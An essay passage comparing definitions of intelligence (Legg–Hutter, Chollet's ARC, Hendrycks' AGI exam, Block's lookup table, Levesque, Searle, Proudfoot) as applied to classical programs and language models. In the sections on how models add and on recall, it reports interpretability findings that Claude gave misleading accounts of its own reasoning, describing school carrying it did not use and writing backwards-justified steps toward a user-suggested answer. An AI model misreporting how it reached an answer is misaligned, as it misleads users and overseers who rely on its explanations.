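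But the specialist in the simplest environment beats the generalist, which would have to earn about 0.89 in every environment to match it. The formula therefore rewards success in simple environments, and range helps only because there are many of them. Using only three environments exaggerates this effect, but it persists in the full formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest.

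This weighting works against language models as well as chess engines. A model's skill at writing to landlords would add almost nothing to its score, because an environment containing a landlord who reads and answers letters would take an enormous program to describe. Its score would depend mostly on tiny games, such as one that rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. A current language model could read the record of moves and rewards as text and would probably spot the pattern. But nobody has calculated its universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter didn't know how well people would do either. They suggested that some learning programs might not score much lower than people.

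Legg and Hutter describe a program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it chooses the action that has led to the best rewards so far, and otherwise it acts at random. On their measure, universal intelligence, they rank it above Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, because the table-keeping program can take advantage of simple patterns almost anywhere. Both are classical programs, since people wrote all their steps, but a student could write the table-keeping one in an afternoon, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

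A classical planner would do badly unless it were given a list of the available actions and their effects, because the environment supplies only observations and rewards. Planning itself does help. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets a much larger reward. A learning program that estimates only the next reward will mostly rest, while one that estimates the next two will climb.

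### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate K for every environment. If someone finds a 500-bit program that describes an environment, they know that the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. To show that it is exactly 500, they would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which of them will eventually finish.

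Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating the score by trying an agent in a large sample of environments, or replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

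A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Describing chess takes a long program in most languages, but someone could design a language in which a two-bit command means "play chess". If the 2-bit and 10-bit environments in the example above swapped complexities, the specialist in the original 10-bit environment would score 0.25 instead of 0.001, while the generalist would still score 0.169.

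The choice of machine matters here because the shortest programs matter most, and ten extra bits of complexity make an environment count about a thousand times less. Mathematicians often ignore the choice because switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That change matters little when the programs are long.

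Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the full reward, or to "hell", where it gets none. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight, so the first action alone determines whether an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. With a suitable choice of machine, even AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, can score near zero.

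Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A defender of the formula could reply that an engine that plays only chess will score low on any machine designed without chess in mind. That seems right, and it is enough to rank a chess engine below a good general learner, but not to rank two general learners that are good at different things, such as a language model and a well-designed classical learning program.

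### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to any definition based only on performance. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained in either way does not show that the system could have mastered a different task.

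Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from that experience. Suppose two people who know the same card games learn a new one. If one plays well after ten rounds and the other after five hundred, the faster learner did better by this measure. The comparison would be unfair if the faster learner also had notes on strategy, since those are extra knowledge. And if both already knew bridge and the new game were bridge with the suits renamed, neither would deserve much credit, because what they knew would carry over almost unchanged.

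A hand-coded chess engine gains no skill. It plays its thousandth game as well as its first, and it can't play a different game until someone rewrites it. Its score on Chollet's measure is therefore near zero, however well it plays chess. Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces to do a task. The engine is a skill program, and its programmers were the intelligent system. He says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

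On this view, the AI effect is reasonable for chess, because a person has to learn the game to play it well and an engine doesn't.

Planners are a harder case because they solve kinds of problems that their programmers never saw. Chollet allows that a program that doesn't learn can still generalize if it handles situations new to both the program and its developers. But he denies that a sorting program generalizes to new lists when someone has proved that it sorts every list correctly, because a new list then involves no relevant uncertainty. A planner with complete and correct rules is in much the same position. Most of the uncertainty in a delivery problem is about what to include in the description, and a person decides that.

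Language models have the opposite problem, which is too much experience. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good actions for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would never improve. His real examples include OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

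In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks in general were like the program with the store of situations. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so by his measure it gets little credit for answering common legal questions well and much more for handling something truly unfamiliar.

It is also unclear whether Chollet's measure should score a language model or the procedure that trained it. He says that when a training procedure produces a network to play one game, the procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. By that reasoning, the intelligence belongs to the training procedure, not the model people talk to. But he also counts a program as an intelligent system if it can take a new puzzle and write another program to solve it, and current language models can do this with their weights fixed.

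### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to move every red shape down until it touches something. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. The solver needs only the kinds of knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as knowing that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers and judge simple shapes and distances.

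At first, a classical program did better than language models on this test, which was designed to detect real intelligence. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, wrote a collection of small operations on grids, such as cutting out a shape or reflecting it, and had the computer try combinations until one fitted the examples. This solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year, solved practically none. Chollet, however, would give the programmer much of the credit for choosing useful operations.

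Language models have since overtaken the classical programs. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as nearly saturated. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

One of the leading systems resembles the 2020 winner in that it searches for a program that fits the examples, but the programs come from a language model instead of a person's fixed list of operations. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how several copies of an openly available language model each write small programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another copy then inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

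The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, much as in Legg and Hutter's framework. Scores depend heavily on the "harness", the ordinary software that connects a language model to the game.

| System | Harness or conditions | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
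| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Special adapter | 100% |
| 2026 competition winner | Competition rules | 72.56% |
| Frieder's system | Competition rules, public leaderboard | 75.56% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better with the company's own harness. That harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record when it became too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

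The higher scores seem a fairer measure of what the models can do, since nobody would test a person's reasoning by wiping their memory after every move. But those scores measure a language model combined with conventional software.

None of these percentages measures intelligence in Chollet's sense, because they show how many puzzles a system solves, not how efficiently it learned to solve them. He wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Language models don't meet this condition, because they are trained on text about almost everything, including puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competitions, partly accounts for efficiency by publishing what each system costs to run. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives a cost of about $26,000 for the model's 62.7%. *The ARC of Progress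 towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Cost is only a rough proxy for knowledge and experience, but some cheap systems also needed very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. AlexNot, the program Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain each puzzle, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Both systems arguably gained more skill relative to what they started with than a language model does, yet few people would call either of them intelligent.

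Chollet has a good reply, which is that efficiency has to be measured over a range of tasks. Vakde's network only solves ARC puzzles. Case and Danger adapted their method to find equations in scientific and business data, but that is still a narrow range, and they chose the basic ideas the program works with. Over the range of tasks people care about, a language model gains skills that neither system could gain. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, which Chollet admits is subjective. He uses human tasks as the standard because he thinks people wouldn't recognise intelligence in a system that shared none of their tasks.

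*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Legg and Hutter had already argued against judging intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But this doesn't count against Chollet's main point, which is about knowledge and practice. If the rat needed a thousand times as much practice as the person, people probably would think it less intelligent.

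### An exam based on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used a theory of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. They score an AI on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), these domains come from a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones that a purely digital system doesn't need.

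| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

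A chess engine would score at most 10%, even with full marks for reasoning, which examiners wouldn't give it because it can reason only about chess. The same goes for a planner. So this definition puts a wide gap between today's language models and any specialised program, and of the four it comes closest to the distinction people make. Both language models' totals are out of date, since GPT-5 is more than a year old and language models have become much better at reasoning.

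However, Hendrycks and colleagues were defining human-level general intelligence, not intelligence itself. GPT-5's score of 57% means it fell well short of a well-educated adult. Their definition sets no lower score at which intelligence begins, so it can't be used to decide whether a system that scores 57% is intelligent.

The zeros for long-term storage are the strangest part of the table, because databases are made to store information. GPT-5 scored zero because talking to it doesn't change its weights. A user who explains their job to it on Monday has to explain it again on Thursday, unless other software saves the conversation.

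But exact storage is only part of what people mean by a good memory. Suppose someone hears that a colleague's daughter has moved to Leeds, and three days later suggests visiting her when the colleague mentions a trip there. Nobody told them to store the fact or asked them to look it up. A database keeps what people enter and returns it when they ask, so it would earn only some of the marks for storage. A language model connected to a database could do more, because it can select facts to save and retrieve them when they are relevant. Frieder's agents did something like this in ARC-AGI-3, keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

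A collection of narrow programs could also take the exam, and the total score wouldn't distinguish it from one versatile system. A collection that got full marks for storage, retrieval and speed and none for anything else would score 30%, which is higher than GPT-4's total. It might not manage this in practice, since a person would first have to put many of the questions into the right format.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter objected to IQ tests for machines because a computer taking one could be just a collection of specialised procedures for answering common test questions. The total score of a bundle of programs built for three domains would not indicate how well it performs outside those domains. A language model's total is more informative because models that score well on one test tend to score well on others.

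### New goals and trained achievement

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a person's greatest capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's greatest capacity to achieve a new goal. To measure intelligence, a tester needs standard tasks that are new to the test-taker and have objectively correct answers.

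The word "new" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise, which come from teaching and practice. A locksmith who opens a familiar lock in ten seconds shows expertise, while someone who gets past an unfamiliar kind shows intelligence, even if it takes an hour. Gilles Gignac, who also worked on the study that found a common factor in language models' test scores, concluded with Szodorai that the evidence so far supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence.

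This verdict was reasonable in 2024, because most of the evidence came from exams, but it is much less convincing now. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Its training text can't have contained the proof, because nobody had found one. In ARC-AGI-3 games, players aren't even told the goal. Both tasks meet Gignac and Szodorai's conditions far better than an exam does.

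But classical programs have also solved open problems. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s problem in the algebra of logic. One new result is therefore not enough to separate language models from classical programs. The newer systems differ from EQP in the range of new goals they reach, which are of very different kinds, while EQP could only look for proofs in a particular kind of algebra.

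The definition also doesn't specify how new a goal has to be. A chess engine presumably doesn't meet it, because the goal is always to win at chess, even though nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. It is less clear whether a classical planner does. Corrêa and colleagues gave planners hundreds of new problems, each with its own goal. If every new delivery problem counts as a new goal, the best planners were about as intelligent on that test as the best language models. If only a new kind of goal counts, the planners do much worse, because someone had to describe each kind of problem for them. The same difficulty arises with a route planner whenever a driver enters a new destination.

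Gignac and Szodorai could borrow Chollet's distinctions between new examples of a known task, new tasks in a familiar area, and tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. A route to an unfamiliar village is a new example of a known task, while an ARC-AGI-3 game with unknown rules is at least a new task. If a definition required success at new tasks, route planners would fail and current language models would pass.

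### Where the definitions put each system

The table compares the four definitions with a checklist of the textbook abilities. Most entries are estimates because few researchers have applied these definitions to classical programs.

| Definition | Chess engine | Classical planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Very low, unless it can also learn the rules | Probably higher, but nobody has calculated it |
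| Chollet | Near zero | Low, because people supply the rules | Higher, with a large deduction for its training |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10% at best | About 10% at best | 27% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-5 |
| Gignac and Szodorai | Fails, because its goal never changes | Depends on how new a goal must be | Mainly achievement in 2024, a much stronger case now |
| Plain checklist | Passes | Passes | Passes |

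A system meets the checklist's criteria if it can remember, reason, plan and decide, on any subject. A chess engine can therefore meet every criterion within chess alone. The engine stores the position, works out what follows from each move, plans several moves ahead and picks one.

The checklist lacks a requirement that the abilities work together, so that one system can use what it remembers to plan something nobody prepared it for. Adding more abilities to the list wouldn't help much, because engineers could write a separate program for each one. Requiring better performance wouldn't help either, because classical programs still outperform language models on some of the abilities already listed.

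Psychologists' definitions usually require generality. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, much as an AI textbook might. But the statement first calls intelligence "a very general mental capability", and gives those abilities as examples of what it involves. A chess engine fails this definition only because of the words "very general".

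## Does it matter how a machine arrives at the right answer?

How a machine arrives at its answers matters, because a machine that only looked up stored replies would not be intelligent, however sensible the replies were. But this can't explain why people apply the word to language models and not to ordinary programs. A route planner also works out its answers, using a short, exact method that anyone can check. A language model works out some answers and recalls others, and researchers have traced how it does so in only a few simple cases.

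### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than average. His argument relies on an imaginary machine that takes an hour-long Turing test.

A person can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list them all and keep only those in which one side always makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

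The machine then only has to search the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It always has a sensible reply because the list covers everything the judge could type.

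Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". In a later version of the argument, *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) compared it to a jukebox, because if the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in that exact conversation. Block concluded that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on what happens inside.

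One objection is that the same reasoning would give programmers the credit for every intelligent machine. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He also didn't require machines to think like people. If friendly Martians turned out to have very different mental processes from ours, he wrote, it would be chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent after all.

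Another objection is that Block changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside the machine. He answered with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. People who thought Jones a genius would change their minds when they found out, but they would still mean the same thing by "intelligent".

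Some philosophers don't accept that the table is obviously unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the example must not involve sentient beings acting out all the possible replies. Otherwise much real thinking goes into the table before the test begins, which makes it harder to say that no intelligence was involved. Block had partly anticipated this by arguing that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that it can't discuss this morning's news, but Block pointed out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

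### Why nobody could build it

The table would be too large to build. Suppose the keyboard has 30 symbols and the whole conversation is 1,000 characters long, which is about 200 words or a minute of speech. The number of possible strings is 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing one string on every atom would cover only strings of up to 54 characters, which is about enough for the question "Do you think my sister should take the job in Lisbon?" without an answer.

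Most of these strings are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only plausible English. By a common estimate, each extra character only about doubles the number of plausible texts, because the earlier characters make most continuations unlikely. That still leaves about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 characters.

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, and considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physical laws.

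The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this but asks what a conversation can show about machines that could exist. He generously assumes that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that filled all of it could cover conversations of up to about 670 characters of English, or less than a minute of talk.

Signals also take time to cross a machine the size of the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a more realistic storage density, could only pass a test of less than six seconds. Shieber writes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a test that short "is no Turing Test at all".

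A judge can ask only a few of the possible questions, so a machine might pass by storing answers to just those few. Shieber gives a statistical reply. Suppose the judge picks questions at random from all the possible ones, and the machine gives sensible answers to at least 75% of those it is asked. If it could answer no more than half of all possible questions, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 500 after 100 questions, and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000. A machine that can answer half of all possible questions can answer far more than it could store, so it must generate its replies from something much smaller than a list of them.

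This is a good answer to Block for real machines, but it depends on the judge choosing questions at random. Real judges don't, and most of those in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests made small talk, which a programmer could prepare for. Shieber also claims only to have answered Block, not to have shown that passing the test proves intelligence. A small program can generate replies quite unintelligently, as ELIZA did with its templates.

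### Two ways to add twenty numbers

Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, uses a simpler task to show the difference between looking up an answer and working it out. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list.

Suppose a person finds the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers by looking it up in a book. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. The person finds the entry that matches all twenty numbers and copies out the sum printed there. Nobody would call this adding, but the book can't exist because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

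The other book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for adding each column from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. One more page would extend the pamphlet to lists of any length, while the giant book would not work for twenty-one numbers.

The pamphlet also contains a lookup table, so using a table is not in itself cheating. Levesque imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, a total of 10²⁰ entries, which was about the limit of what anyone could build at the time. A person who used it repeatedly to add up a list of twenty numbers would still be adding, only in larger steps. But if the task were just to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup would give the answer, and the person would not be adding.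 Whether a machine is merely looking up the answer therefore depends on how much of the task the table covers.

Levesque concludes that nobody could fake summing twenty numbers without in effect adding them, and that open-ended conversation must be even harder to fake. His argument about sums is convincing, because any method that takes numbers apart and reliably produces the right total deserves to be called addition. It is less clear that every method of reliably producing sensible replies deserves to be called understanding, since Block denied this. Even if a giant table is ruled out, many other methods remain, and some of them might also be unintelligent.

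The pamphlet is also a classical program. A pocket calculator follows much the same steps, and hardly anyone thinks it is intelligent.

### Searle's Chinese room

Levesque was mainly answering the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a book of rules for replying to messages in Chinese. He follows the rules so well that people outside think a native speaker is writing the replies, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the argument's broader conclusion that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

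The main reply to Searle is that he only carries out the rules, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on what the book contains. If it were a table too large to exist, the story would show little. If it were a workable set of rules, someone who had memorised it might well have learned Chinese.

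The Chinese room argument can't explain why people judge the two kinds of program differently, because if it works, it shows that neither understands anything. Searle could carry out Dijkstra's method with a pencil and a map, and with enough patience he could also do the multiplications that produce a language model's next word.

### Classical programs under this requirement

Most of the classical programs discussed so far would easily meet a definition of intelligence that required a system to work out its answers by a method much smaller than a list of them. The map of Western Europe has more than 300 trillion pairs of starting points and destinations, and Dijkstra's short procedure works for all of them. Faster planners store some shortcuts in advance, but these are like Levesque's device for adding pairs. They save work on parts of a journey, and the program still has to put the parts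 together.

Wang's theorem prover passes even more clearly, because it uses a few rules to settle every statement in its branch of logic. A database that only returns the records people entered would fail, because it works like Block's machine on a smaller scale. So this requirement is stricter than the textbook checklist, but the programs it excludes don't match the ones people consider unintelligent.

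Block cites a related requirement from Newell and Simon, that an intelligent system has to stop its search from growing out of control as a task gets longer. A planner does this when it finds a delivery plan among 10²⁸ situations without checking them all. Newell and Simon had classical programs in mind, so it isn't surprising that these programs meet the requirement.

People can also read a classical program and confirm that it works this way. This makes it easier to be sure that the program passes, but being readable isn't part of being intelligent, since nobody can read a person's brain in the same way.

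### How a language model adds

Language models are harder to judge because their developers don't understand how they do most things, as Anthropic, which makes Claude, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this by tracing how signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku combined to produce particular answers.

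In one of their examples, the model added 36 and 59 using two groups of signals. One group estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit. The second group included a signal that became active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which made an answer ending in 5 more likely. Together the two groups led to 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school.

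The model recalls that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, much as the person with Levesque's pamphlet looks it up in the ten-by-ten table. But it works out the whole sum by combining that fact with an estimate, which is an unusual kind of calculation.

Larger sums show more clearly that memory alone can't explain a model's answers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. There are 10³⁰ such problems, and the model has only about 4 billion weights, so it can't contain a table of the answers.

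The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for any carry into a digit before it writes the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14, or 1.4 hundreds, and the units column adds up to 11, or 0.11 hundreds. Together they make 1.51 hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

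Wen and colleagues found both the column total and something like the 1.51 in the model's internal signals. They think the model estimates the second figure imprecisely and then in effect rounds it down. If the true figure is 0.98, a small error can push the estimate above 1, and the model then writes a digit one too high. This would explain why many of its mistakes are off by exactly one. The researchers could read the correct digit from the internal signals in cases where the model wrote the wrong one.

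By Levesque's standard, this is addition of a sort, since the model takes the numbers apart and combines the results. But he also wanted a general competence that carries over to longer lists, and language models make more of these mistakes as the list gets longer. The pamphlet doesn't have this problem, and a language model can avoid it by writing out the school method step by step or using a calculator, in which case it is following a classical procedure.

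Researchers don't agree on one description of how neural networks do arithmetic. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) cites two 2025 papers with contrasting titles. One attributes language models' arithmetic to "a bag of heuristics", while the other reports a "universal abstract algorithm" in neural networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. Another 2025 paper is titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. These accounts may all be partly right, because different networks can learn different methods, and one network can use several.

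### How much is recall?

Language models do sometimes recall text word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including names and phone numbers. Some of these passages had appeared in only one document. When the model reproduces a passage this way, it is doing roughly what Block's machine does. Recall can also be only part of how a model reaches an answer, as it seems to have been when GPT-4 decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones.

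A correct answer can also come with a misleading explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user suggested an answer to a hard math problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led to it. If the suggestion was right, a teacher who saw only the written steps would give full marks for a calculation the model hadn't done. A route planner can't do this, because its recorded steps are the ones that produced the route.

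Some researchers argue that the way language models produce text shows that they do not think. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes a model's output as a random walk on a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and never on whether a statement is true. On this view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better but works in fundamentally the same way.

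This describes how a model selects its words, but not how it arrives at the probabilities. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. No model could store the next-token probabilities for each of them, for the same reason that nobody could build Block's table, so it has to calculate them from the text it receives. When Qwen3-4B adds, that calculation involves column totals and carries, which are facts about the sum and not just about which words tend to occur together.

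Arithmetic is an easy case for a language model because the text of a sum contains everything needed to solve it, whereas text about dogs only describes them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of what it takes for an internal state to represent something. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have stable tendencies to act, which they consider necessary for beliefs and desires.

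### Could a stricter requirement favour language models?

Language models therefore meet the requirement to work things out, but less clearly than a route planner does. A definition would rank language models above route planners only if it required some kind of processing that language models have and classical programs lack.

The amount of calculation alone doesn't explain why people call language models intelligent. A language model does billions of multiplications for each token, far more than a simple planner does for a route. But a weather forecast also takes an enormous amount of calculation, and people don't call forecasting programs intelligent.

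Another possible difference is that the language model found its own method, while programmers gave the planner Dijkstra's algorithm. This fits Block's complaint that his machine only repeated what its programmers had thought of. However, this difference concerns the model's history, not what happens when it answers. If a typist entered exactly the same weights by chance, the resulting program would process every question just as the trained model does, although it had never learned anything. If the typed program's history makes it less intelligent, the definition requires learning, and one could argue, as Chollet might, that the credit belongs to the training procedure.

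Block thought that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what this was, but suggested that it might involve applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. A planner also applies such principles if they only have to cover one kind of problem. The criterion favours language models only if it also requires flexibility, meaning that the same system must be able to use the principles on many kinds of problem, including ones that nobody prepared it for.

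A requirement about process can't favour language models over ordinary programs unless it includes learning or flexibility. Once a definition requires flexibility, the rest of the process requirement makes little practical difference. It is needed to exclude Block's machine, which would seem as flexible as a person if judged only by its conversation, but nobody can build that machine. Databases and scripted chatbots would fail a test of flexibility anyway, as long as the testers asked for things the programmers had not foreseen.

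## Should a definition of intelligence follow people's judgement or correct it?

A definition of intelligence should start from people's judgement but be able to correct it. Nobody would accept a definition under which rocks are intelligent and people aren't. But if a definition followed every judgement, Deep Blue would have become less intelligent when Kasparov compared it to an alarm clock, years after IBM had retired it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much people's judgement should count. Some think that this judgement helps make a machine intelligent, while others think that it overlooks a small amount of intelligence in ordinary programs. Others think people are right to look for a range of abilities, and a few would rather stop using the word.

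### Intelligence as something judges help to decide

If intelligence is a response-dependent concept like "funny", nobody can tell whether a machine is intelligent by studying the machine alone, because the answer depends partly on how people judge it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing had this in mind when he called intelligence an "emotional concept". In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), she compares intelligence with colour and beauty.

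Comparing intelligence to colour doesn't make intelligence a matter of taste. An object is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light, so someone who is colour-blind or sees it under a green lamp can be wrong about it. A response-dependent account of intelligence therefore has to specify who the normal judges are and what conditions they should judge in.

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, finds that the Turing test both follows people's judgement and corrects it. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge, one who isn't an expert on machines, in a game where the judge may raise almost any subject. The free choice of subject makes the game much harder than Turing's earlier version, which used only chess. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's lookup-table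 machine, since nobody could build it.

Proudfoot argues that the game also guards against the tendency to humanise machines. The judge questions a person and a machine and must say which is which, so the tendency should affect both conversations equally. Judges also hate to be fooled, and in early contests for the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test competition, they preferred mistaking a person for a machine to mistaking a machine for a person.

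Proudfoot's reading explains why Turing used a judge instead of giving the machine a list of tasks, and it doesn't make intelligence a matter of public opinion. Shlomo Danziger, another philosopher, thinks Turing's concern was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. On that view, surveys about ChatGPT would help decide whether it is intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing called it "absurd" to answer the question with a Gallup poll.

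But the Turing test results make her criterion look doubtful. A machine meets it by fooling judges at least as often as a man pretending to be a woman does in the same game. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person about twice as often with instructions to play a character as without them. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how well it played a part.

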